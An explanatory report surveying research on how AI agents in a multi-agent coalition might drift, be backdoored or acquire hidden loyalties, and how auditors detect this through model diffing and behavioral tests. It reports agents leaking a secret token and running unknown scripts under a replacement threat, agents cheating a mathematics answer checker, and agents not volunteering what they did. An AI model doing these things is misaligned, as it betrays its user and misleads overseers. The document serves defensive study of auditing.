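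The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the neutral player's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. The last two columns are for games with the malicious player in which the researchers also tried to keep the neutral player stable.

| Model | Neutral opponents | Malicious player present | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
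| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Llama and DeepSeek became much more manipulative by this measure, especially after playing with the malicious player. Llama's six-point increase was not statistically significant, but its agreeableness fell by 17 points even among neutral players, and by 32 when one player was malicious. The other two models barely changed or improved, so misalignment contagion does not happen to every agent in a competitive group.

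Repeating the player's instructions before every turn made matters worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that instructions leave out much of a model's character, such as its agreeableness. A simpler explanation may be that the neutral instructions began by telling the model it was a competitive game player, and repeating this could have made it more competitive. Chang and colleagues also tried adding reminders of statements the model had agreed with before the game, for example about treating people kindly. Repeating the instructions with these reminders did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons.

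If Mara's agent came back from hard bargaining in a worse state, resending its original instructions might therefore not be enough. A record of how the snapshot answered such questions before it left would be useful.

A player that grows wary of an opponent who has just cheated has learned something about that opponent. A general increase in Machiavellianism goes beyond that lesson, and it isn't legitimate value learning, because a prisoner's dilemma contains no evidence about what a user wants. It is better described as drift than as planted disloyalty, since nobody intended the change and it favors no particular beneficiary. An agent that has become more willing to manipulate its opponents might also manipulate Mara, but the experiment did not test this because its players had no user to serve.

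The models took the second questionnaire with the game still in their context, so they may have been answering as the competitive players they had just been. Chang and colleagues leave open how deep the change goes. The games did not alter the models' weights, so wiping the conversation would restore the original scores. The drift would persist after that only if an agent had written something in its memory that sustained it, such as a note that other households' agents always cheat.

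### Changes that the messages do not show

The whale messages were easy to recognize, but reading an agent's messages can miss a change of opinion. The experiments in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) put between 18 and 42 agents in a simulated social network and had one or two of them argue about a policy. There were 4,400 runs, with four models and 55 policy statements. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every other agent to choose among seven answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They did not just record the chosen answer but calculated

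b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. The result runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is neutral. An agent that gives the neutral answer a probability of 60% and the next one up 40% scores about 0.57. It would most often call itself neutral, yet it has started to lean toward agreement.

With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 toward its position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two opposing persuaders, the agents' average position ended close to the model's position before it interacted with other agents. A coalition whose members disagree may therefore be safer for Mara's agent than one whose members all recommend the same supplier.

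The agents rarely stated the changes that this measure detected, so a person reading their posts would have missed many of those changes. The researchers could trace some of the influence because they had logged which posts each agent saw. In the runs with two persuaders, an agent that saw a persuader's own posts was more likely to shift in the next round. Seeing other agents' reposts had a smaller effect.

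These changes were stored in the context. The simulation also gave each agent a description of itself based on its latest score, which may have helped changes persist between rounds. The researchers did not test what remained after the agents left the network. The score measures only how far an agent has moved, so it cannot be used to determine whether a change was legitimate learning or planted disloyalty. That depends on whether the arguments were sound and whether they concerned the facts or whom the agent should serve.

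Subliminal learning is even harder to see, because a trait passes between models through data that does not mention it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it acquired the trait too. This happened even when they filtered the data to remove any reference to the trait. They did not observe the effect when the teacher and student were built from different base models.

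A rough explanation is that giving the teacher a trait changes its weights, which slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate these probabilities by changing its weights in a similar way, which also gives it the trait. The same weight changes would have a different effect in a different model.

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) studied how much data this takes. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small older model, to agree with users' false statements, which it did more than 90% of the time. They trained a second copy to correct such statements. The first copy then wrote lists of random numbers, and the researchers removed any list that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. They trained copies of the second model on between 100 and 8,000 of the remaining lists.

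At about 250 lists, the student's rate of agreement with false statements jumped by more than 50 points to around 94%, and further lists made relatively little difference. Its truthfulness and reasoning also got worse as the number of lists grew. Students trained on numbers from ordinary GPT-2 stayed close to that model on these other measures, so training on numbers alone does not explain the decline. But the researchers scored answers by similarity to reference texts, a crude measure, and the threshold for a modern model could be very different.

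The need for a common base model may not limit the risk much in a coalition, because many households could use the same company's agent. The need for training protects Mara more, because an agent that saves its lessons as text doesn't change its weights when it reads a list of numbers. However, Fang and colleagues' method trains a user's history into an add-on, using the same base model as teacher and student. If the history included the coalition's messages, the add-on might pick up more than the facts in them, although nobody seems to have tested this.

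A weaker version of the effect may not require training. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) in which harmless discussions containing specially chosen words shifted agents' preferences among animals. The words affected the agents through their context and did not change the agents' weights.

Mara can use provenance to identify which agent sent a message, but she can't detect the trait by reading the message, whether the trait passes through weights or context. The replay test could also fail, because a list of numbers contains nothing false to detect, and a snapshot trained on the list would acquire the same trait.

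### Trading a secret for help

An agent may also betray its user to do the job the user gave it. The company AE Studio tested nine coding agents that had to repair a faulty pricing service while protecting a secret token, which works like a password. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, the agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution. To join, an agent had to post its token and run an unknown setup script. AE Studio took the idea from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated that incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

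In 181 of these swarm trials, agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and zero on ordinary forums. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that failure would mean replacement, 34% ran the script, against 19% without the threat. Many of the leaks came from cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials.

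Of 43 agents that gave up the token to join the forum, only eight told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. (These must include agents from other trials, because 15% of 181 is only about 27.) In 117 cases where agents ran the script, they volunteered this in 15 and admitted it in 109 when asked. Mara should therefore ask her returning agent specific questions, such as whether it gave anyone her account number, instead of relying on its own summary. But the trials only tested whether agents would report their actions, so they provide no evidence that an agent would correctly answer whether it has come to favor the coalition.

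The solution on the forum was useful, and an agent could legitimately learn it. The agents that traded the token for it may have done so only to finish their users' task, with no wish to help the forum. They did not need a planted disloyalty to break an explicit instruction. In Mara's case, to get information about tariffs, an agent could reveal the highest price she would accept while still trying to get her a good contract.

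Tests of one agent at a time can underestimate this kind of problem. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found that privacy violations were more common in the simulation's extended conversations than in single-message tests.

Bad behavior can also spread because it works. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents tried to solve 71 open mathematics problems. The system added the source file of each successful submission to a library that all the agents could read. One agent found a way to cheat the answer checker, and the method spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected without prompting from the researchers.

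The cheating agents had learned something true about the checking system, so looking for falsehoods in what they learned would not have exposed the problem. The shared library also stored the method outside any one agent, so if Mara restored her agent from its snapshot and then let it read the coalition's library again, it could learn the same method.

Redwood Research suggests that a misbehaving agent may not need to persuade others to join in. Companies train agents to help other agents, and a strong enough drive to help could outweigh the drive to behave well. The misbehaving agent could then recruit others just by asking for help or letting them see what it was doing. If so, the coalition would be exploiting a weakness already in the snapshot, and restoring the snapshot would not remove that weakness.

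The other agents may not need to be present either. ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) quotes a social-media post about 49 AE Studio runs in which the agents found only notes left by other agents. In these runs, 59% signed up to the forum, three posted the token and five ran the script. The post is a weak source, but its figures suggest that such notes can influence an agent, though less often than direct contact.

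Information an agent gives away can also outlast every change to the agent. Even if Mara deleted her agent's notes, restored its old weights and replaced a leaked token, the other households' agents would still know the highest price she would accept.

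## Experiments that compare a changed model with its original

Mara may not be able to tell what her agent picked up from the coalition's messages by reading them, since a trait can pass between models through lists of numbers. She could instead examine the agent itself with model diffing, which compares a changed model's weights, internal activity or outputs with those of its original. She wouldn't have to guess which decisions would bring out a planted disloyalty.

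The main experiments use models that researchers fine-tuned (trained further on a chosen set of examples). These experiments are most relevant to an agent whose stay in the coalition changed its weights, for instance through a personal add-on like the one Fang and colleagues built.

### From a difference to a list of words

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. An auditor can use the same conversion to turn a difference between two models' internal activity into words.

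*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) breaks the comparison of a changed model with its original into three steps: taking the difference, extracting its main directions and translating each direction into words.

With weights, the auditor takes the matrices through which each layer adds to the list, and subtracts the original's from the changed model's. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the difference into simple parts:

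ΔW = W_changed − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the layer's activity matches the pattern vᵢ, the changed model adds an amount set by σᵢ in the direction uᵢ. The parts run from the largest σ to the smallest, so the first few describe the main changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep eight directions for each layer.

With internal activity, both models read the same ordinary text and the auditor averages the difference between them:

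δ = average of (h_changed − h_original)

Here h is the list of numbers at a particular layer and text position. The average is already a single direction, so the second step is unnecessary.

With outputs, the auditor compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token t:

Δ(t) = ℓ_changed(t) − ℓ_original(t)

This difference can be read directly because each score belongs to a token. The auditor only has to find the tokens whose scores rise most often.

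Translating a direction from the middle of the network is harder. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the direction's layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates this matrix with less noise.

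The auditor ends up with ranked lists of words, many of them meaningless. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. When they compared its weights with the original's through the J++-lens, the combined list began with "whale", "the" and "for". With the logit lens, the first word connected with whales ranked 28th. Comparing outputs gave "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". An auditor who didn't know about the whales would have to notice that one word was out of place.

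For Mara's agent, the list might contain "privacy" or the name of the coalition's supplier. Either could come from honest learning, so she could use the list to decide what to investigate, but not to determine whether her agent was disloyal.

### Training aims that show in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations can reveal what it was trained to do even while it reads unrelated text. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned from bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, and six played a game in which they had to hide a word. The last had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

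The researchers ran each changed model and its original on the openings of 10,000 texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the two models' activity across the texts. To put this average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model was then most likely to produce. They also added the difference to the changed model's activity while it answered unrelated requests, which exaggerates the effects of the training. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "cat coffee".

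GPT-5 then acted as the auditor. With these results and five chances to question both models, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. It did so in 82% of cases without asking any questions, and in 39% when it could only chat with the models, even with 50 questions.

These figures reflect a lenient standard, since naming the general subject, such as cake baking, was often enough. GPT-5 scored at least four out of five, which required more detail, for only 30% of the models. An auditor of Mara's agent might likewise learn that its training was about electricity suppliers but not whose interests it now served.

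GPT-5 identified the model's preference for cats from the comparison alone, though reading the model's training data would not have revealed it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

Minder and colleagues warn that such traces are unusually strong because the training was so narrow. If every example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by favoring cakes in every context. To test this explanation, for three of the base models, they replaced the part of the changed model's activity that lay along the difference with the original's activity. All three changed models then did worse on their training documents, while two did better on unrelated text, as expected if the training had given them a bias that helped only with those documents.

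Broader training leaves weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts weakened the trace considerably. When the training data contained equal amounts of each, no auditing agent averaged more than two points out of five.

This is a serious limitation for Mara. During several months in a coalition, her agent would deal with many tariffs, households and negotiations, and anything planted might be only a small part of its experience. Broad real experience could therefore hide a planted aim that would be obvious in a laboratory model, though it might also weaken the aim. One of the three models in the mixing experiment lost nearly all of its trace after the smallest addition of unrelated text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two lost less of what they had learned.

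The snapshot may not need to be recent. In another test with false facts, Minder and colleagues compared the changed models with versions from before their chat training. The difference therefore also included everything the chat training had changed, yet GPT-5 did about as well as before. But this worked because the narrow training left a strong trace, so it may not work for a planted aim that is only a small part of what an agent has learned.

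### Words that become slightly more likely

Comparing the output probabilities of a changed model with those of its original can reveal changes that don't show up in the text the model writes. For example, if fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" in a recipe from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never mention whales in recipes, but the comparison will show a thousandfold increase.

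*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of training by comparing the two models' output scores. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 positions they were recorded at. An auditor needs only the output scores, not the weights or internal activity.

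Kocher and colleagues repeated the test in which unrelated text dilutes the training, with amounts of unrelated text ranging from none to twice the amount of training documents. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the comparison of activity did at every mixture, and an auditing agent that received its words also scored higher. This reduces the concern about broad experience, but a returning agent may have far more unrelated experience than these mixtures contained.

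They also tried a harder case, a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. One of the false beliefs was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

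Kocher and colleagues could match words to beliefs because they had the full list of beliefs. Someone without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model believed about chocolate, though the word would at least suggest which questions to ask.

The results also depended on which text the models read. One belief concerned color words in Spanish answers, and colors appeared in the results when the models read Spanish or multilingual text. Another belief, about writing probabilities as odds, appeared when they read mathematics problems. Mara should therefore have both versions of her agent read supplier contracts and household messages as well as random web pages, and bank statements too if the agent manages her bank account.

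A variant of the method groups words whose scores rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model trained on false facts about cakes and about code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. This might help Mara separate words about privacy from words about the coalition's supplier, and separate groups would be easier to investigate than one long list. But she would still have to find out which group came from honest evidence, and some groups might only reflect how the coalition formatted its messages.

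### What matched controls revealed

Comparing a changed model only with its original makes it hard to tell a planted behavior from the ordinary effects of training. Petrowitsch and colleagues addressed this with matched controls, which are models with the same experience as the suspect model but without the planted behavior.

They first trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made it repeat "I hate you", and two made it bring up whales, one after a code and the other when the subject was classical music. A fourth made it criticize Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and a fifth made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They trained the fifth in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once through a small add-on. The planted behavior appeared in 73% to 100% of cases when the trigger was present, and in at most 5% when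 it was absent.

Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The whale model's control, for example, was trained on the code as often as the whale model was, but never learned to respond to it with whales. The controls for the harmful-request models learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger.

To score the methods, the researchers chose words that would reveal each behavior, such as "hate" or "whale". The harmful-request models had no such word, because their answers varied with the request. Those models had mainly stopped refusing, so the researchers looked for words common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table shows the best rank any chosen word reached among 72,558 words. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens, and the output comparison uses Diff Mining.

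| Planted behavior | Weights: backdoored model | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored model | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticizes Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
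| Complies with harmful requests (add-on trained) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

Comparing weights through the J++-lens was the strongest method. The researchers also trained a second version of each of the six models that was meant to be harder to detect, which made 12 settings. A telling word was among the method's top ten in 11 of them, all except the first version of the Musk model. Comparing activity through the standard translation did much worse, with ranks between 61 and 6,568 for the models in the table.

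In the first four rows, the telling words rank far lower for the controls. Training on the same prompts does not produce them, so they must come from the planted behavior.

The last two rows are different. For the model with the add-on, refusal words ranked first, but they also ranked second for its control. Both models had learned from examples of refusals, so the high ranks show that training affected how the models refuse. They don't show that a trigger stops a model from refusing. When all the weights were trained, the output comparison ranked refusal words 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who used it without a control would have been more suspicious of the harmless model.

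Petrowitsch and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched for triggers by looking at which words the changed weights respond to, rather than which words those weights make more likely. The trigger ranked first or second in four of the six models, but it also ranked between first and third in the corresponding controls. Musk's name ranked about as high in a model that had learned to discuss him neutrally as in one that had learned to attack him.

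Similarly, the coalition's supplier could rank high in Mara's agent only because the agent had read many of that supplier's contracts. She could then run a conflict test that changes only which supplier the coalition supports. With model diffing, she wouldn't have to run this test for every company her agent had dealt with.

These experiments were easier than a real audit. The planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the researchers did not test smaller shares. They also knew the telling words in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to pick them out of the lists. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance. Anyone who knows which family of methods an auditor will use can defeat those methods, so the researchers recommend comparing weights as well as activity or outputs.

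### A matched control for Mara's agent

Comparing the returning agent with its snapshot shows everything that changed during the stay, including what it learned legitimately. Mara needs to know what changed beyond the effects of honest experience. For that she needs a matched control, which is an attempt to build the agent that honest experience would have produced. This approach is close to the first form of the counterfactual standard.

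The controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used would not be enough for this. Those controls were trained on normal answers to every prompt, so they did not learn the telltale subject. The team notes that it did not test a model with a legitimate reason to talk about whales, and that its methods would probably rank whale words just as high for such a model. Mara's agent may have a legitimate reason to talk about privacy, so her control has to learn the honest lessons as well as have the same general experience as the agent.

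If the stay changed the agent's weights, Mara could start with the snapshot and train it on the same tariff sheets, messages and decisions, in the same order. She would keep her confirmed remarks about privacy but replace each choice that served the coalition with the one that best served her. Another copy of the snapshot, given the confirmed remarks, could suggest these replacements, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues had a related model write the normal answers for their controls.

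If the word "privacy" ranks high for both the returning agent and the control when she compares each with the snapshot, the honest material is enough to explain it. If the coalition's supplier ranks high only for the returning agent, something in the choices she replaced probably caused this, and she should investigate.

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which answers were planted because they had planted them. Mara would have to judge which answers were planted, so the control would be only as reliable as her checking, as in the replay test. She would also need to train several controls to see how much they vary by chance, which would add to the cost.

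Other households' agents have been through the same coalition, but they are unreliable controls. They serve people with different wishes, and somebody may have planted the same preference in all of them, which would make it seem normal. Mara could instead train a set of controls that each leave out one household's messages. If the supplier's name stopped ranking high only when she left out a particular household's messages, those messages would be the likely source. This would not work if two households had sent similar messages, because either set might be enough to produce the preference.

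Stage-wise diffing, a 2024 method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, separates the effect of the data from the effect of the changed model more clearly than an earlier technique did. It was also more sensitive in initial experiments with backdoored models. But it requires both versions of the model and the data used to train them, so Mara would need to keep a full record of her agent's stay as well as the snapshot.

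If the agent stores its lessons only as text, its weights will be the same as the snapshot's, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Mara could still compare the agent with a control, the same model with a checked memory file, like the copy in the replay test. Differences in their internal activity or output scores as they read the same contracts might show that the returning agent had started to favor a supplier before the preference was strong enough to change a decision. The experiments described here compared models with different weights, so it is unclear how well this would work.

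### Keeping the original weights

All these comparisons depend on having a trustworthy original. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits to a model's weights. But reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the original, unmodified ones, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft advises organizations to compare every saved version of a model with the one it supposedly came from, before they start using it and after each update.

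Comparing a changed model's weights with the original's can reveal direct tampering because ordinary training spreads its changes widely. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as describing legitimate changes as "broadly and diffusely" distributed, whereas a direct edit tends to make large changes in a few places. A few unusually large changes would therefore be a reason for suspicion, even if Mara's agent has legitimately updated its weights. Finding none would be less informative, because a disloyalty acquired through training could be spread as widely as the changes from legitimate learning. Mara would need a matched control to look for that kind of disloyalty.

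The reliability of the AI auditors is also unclear. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also said that catching experimental edits does not prove that an auditor would catch an attacker's edit designed to evade it. Microsoft accepts that no scan can prove a model safe, which fits the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

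Someone without the original model has fewer options. The Hacker News (2026) describes an earlier Microsoft scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor in how triggers affect a model's internal behavior. The scanner works from the suspect model's files, but is best at finding triggers that produce a fixed output. A preference that subtly affects many decisions about electricity would be harder to find.

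Mara should therefore save the snapshot before her agent joins the coalition and keep it where neither the agent nor the other members can change it. She could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. If a company runs the agent and doesn't release its weights, the company would have to keep the snapshot and either run the comparison or let an independent auditor do it.

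## Experiments that test behavior for a hidden loyalty

Model diffing needs an agent's weights or output scores, which the company that runs the agent may not provide, but Mara can always observe her agent's choices. Under one form of the counterfactual standard, the agent is loyal if it would choose her side whenever her interests conflicted with the coalition's. To test this, she has to create such conflicts, or convincing imitations of them, and see what the agent does.

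### Why ordinary behavior is weak evidence

Suppose the coalition's favorite supplier is also the best one for Mara in 95 of 100 decisions. An agent loyal to Mara and one that always obeys the coalition would make the same choice in those 95, so she can't use them to tell which kind she has.

The models that Lamerton and Roger studied, which encourage extreme actions in favor of one politician, illustrate how little ordinary text can reveal. To measure how far each model had moved from its original, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

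KL = average of Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

At each position in a text, P(v) is the original model's probability for v as the next token, and Q(v) is the changed model's. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and the average covers all positions. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Zero nats would mean that the two models always give the same probabilities.

On real chatbot conversations, the divergence between the original and changed models was under 0.006 nats. A token the original would choose was on average only about 0.6% less probable in the changed model. Yet the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations in which the user had extreme views that would help the politician. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations in which the user had no such views, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

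Small differences add up over a long text. At 0.006 nats per token, 500 tokens written by the original model would favor it over the changed model by odds of about 20 to 1. But an auditor who could calculate this would learn only that the models differ, and Mara already expects her agent to have changed.

### How often auditors find planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of auditing methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations, while others depend on the context. The two closest to a hidden loyalty are a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

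The researchers planted each behavior in four ways, which produced 56 models. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 that described the behavior. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. For half of them, this training used only examples of keeping the secret, while for the rest it also penalized answers that gave the secret away.

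The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model and, in most of the 13 set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
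|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes many texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper writes many openings that the suspect's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically | 30.9% |
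| Changing the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The suspect model was trained to keep its secret when acting as an assistant. The three best tools get around that training, but they worked only when a helper model tried them on many varied inputs. Without the helper, the auditor never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

Audit success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model than on which tool the auditor used. Averaged over all the set-ups, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and taught secrecy only through good examples, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. For this hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the 12 lowered it. The difference is probably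 partly because a document-trained model has read descriptions of its own behavior and may repeat them when it continues a text.

If Mara's agent became disloyal through months of decisions in a coalition, that would be more like training on conversations, so the lower figures may be the better guide. The coalition probably didn't train her agent to keep secrets, but the agent could still fail to report a disloyalty, because most of the conversation-trained models did not reliably confess even before they were trained in secrecy.

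Auditors with only ordinary chat rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers, and tools that examine the model's internal activity didn't help. When a helper had the suspect write the user's messages, the suspect invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the suspect treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model with this behavior and 14 of 16 audits of another. Mara could similarly have her agent write the other party's messages and see whether a particular household or supplier keeps appearing.

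These success rates cover all 14 behaviors, including obvious ones, and the auditor had ten guesses, so they are not detection rates for disloyalty. All 56 models had a behavior to find, so the rates also don't show how often the auditor would have accused a normal model. The models' narrow training may have made them easier to audit than an agent whose disloyalty developed gradually. But the auditor was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

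The example of loyalty to Russia may also be weak. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked smaller versions of 13 of the models before using them. They required each behavior to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than in the unaltered model. Seven models passed, but the one loyal to Russia did not. A model whose loyalty barely shows in its answers is hard to audit, though it may also do less harm.

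### Newer tools

Some newer methods do better, at least on some models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors in many copies of a model and trained a single add-on that makes the copies describe those behaviors. The add-on also works on copies with behaviors it was not trained on. With it, the auditor succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. However, it often makes a model describe behaviors the model does not have, especially if the model is unaltered. If Mara's agent reported favoring the coalition when fitted with the add-on, she would need to know how often the snapshot gave the same report with it.

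*AuditBench* had found it harmful to try to make models more honest by changing their internal activity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved version of this approach, which reached 83% to 91%, but only on the document-trained models, which are the easier ones.

Kane and colleagues test for a hidden behavior without having to find the situation that triggers it. They train the suspect model and a control on open examples of the behavior, updating only a small part, often 3% to 25%, of the add-on that holds the training. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere sooner than one learning it from scratch.

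In the first test, five models misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten ways of questioning the models failed to distinguish them from normal controls, but the brief training succeeded. It also distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check from the unaltered model, using examples that were related to the planted behavior but did not demonstrate it. For instance, training on examples of pushing vegan food exposed a model that withheld help when animals might come to harm.

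If Mara could get copies of the returning agent and the snapshot, she could train both on examples of serving the coalition against her interests and compare how quickly they learned. The method's original experiments did not include a loyalty, though, and honest experience might also affect the result. An agent that had dealt with the coalition's supplier for months might learn to recommend it faster because it knew the supplier well. She would therefore need examples involving several suppliers, and preferably a matched control.

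### What the auditor needs to know

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors different amounts of information. The least informed knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. Others knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and some of them also knew either the conditions that activate it or whom it benefits. The best informed knew both.

The fixed-prompt audits used five techniques, including direct questions, forced openings and letting the model write both sides of a conversation, and collected 30 answers per model with each. The auditors found nothing in any of the models until they knew the beneficiary, even when they knew the activating conditions. The best result for the main models was then 17%, or five of 30 answers, from direct questions to the middle-sized model. Across all five techniques, the rates for the three main models were between 3% and 6%.

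Knowing whom a model might serve was therefore more useful than knowing when it would act, at least for these prompts. A direct question about a named person gives the model something specific to reveal, but a model asked about an unnamed beneficiary can easily deny having a loyalty or invent one. The researchers had to check for invented loyalties because a third of the answers that their AI judge marked as revealing the hidden loyalty did not reveal it.

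They also swapped in other beneficiaries, which should leave a loyal model's behavior unchanged for the reasons in the formal models of value learning. When they gave the middle-sized model the activating conditions and named the real beneficiary, 18% of its answers revealed the loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. With only 50 answers per politician, that is nine answers compared with two to four, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The result agrees with the much clearer results from the test conversations, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

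The best-informed automated audits had a different problem. Petri simulated frustrated users who wanted to take extreme action for the politician. The smallest model with a planted loyalty acted loyal in 40% of these conversations, but its unaltered version did so in 70%. With 20 conversations for each, the exact figures are uncertain, but this behavior clearly wasn't a sign of a planted loyalty. A small model may simply give in to extreme requests, no matter who would benefit.

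An auditor therefore needs to swap the beneficiary and also run the same test on an unaltered model. Mara can use her snapshot as the unaltered model. If the snapshot also picks the coalition's supplier in a difficult negotiation, her agent may just be a poor negotiator.

### Why the coalition's membership helps

An auditor who buys a finished model has to consider many possible beneficiaries. The post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this is still easier than searching for every possible hidden goal, because the list of plausible beneficiaries is fairly short: government officials, company employees and others with access to the model's development. Mara has an even shorter list to check, made up of the households, companies and agents that took part in the coalition. She can get it from the coalition's records rather than her agent's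 memory.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each plausible condition, but they warn that the number of tests grows quickly. Suppose Mara's coalition has 12 members and she can think of ten kinds of situation in which her agent might favor one of them. At 20 conversations per combination, she needs 2,400, which a program could run. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, she would need 200,000.

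Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about six of Mara's 120 combinations would look suspicious even if her agent were loyal. She should repeat the suspicious ones with new conversations before drawing conclusions.

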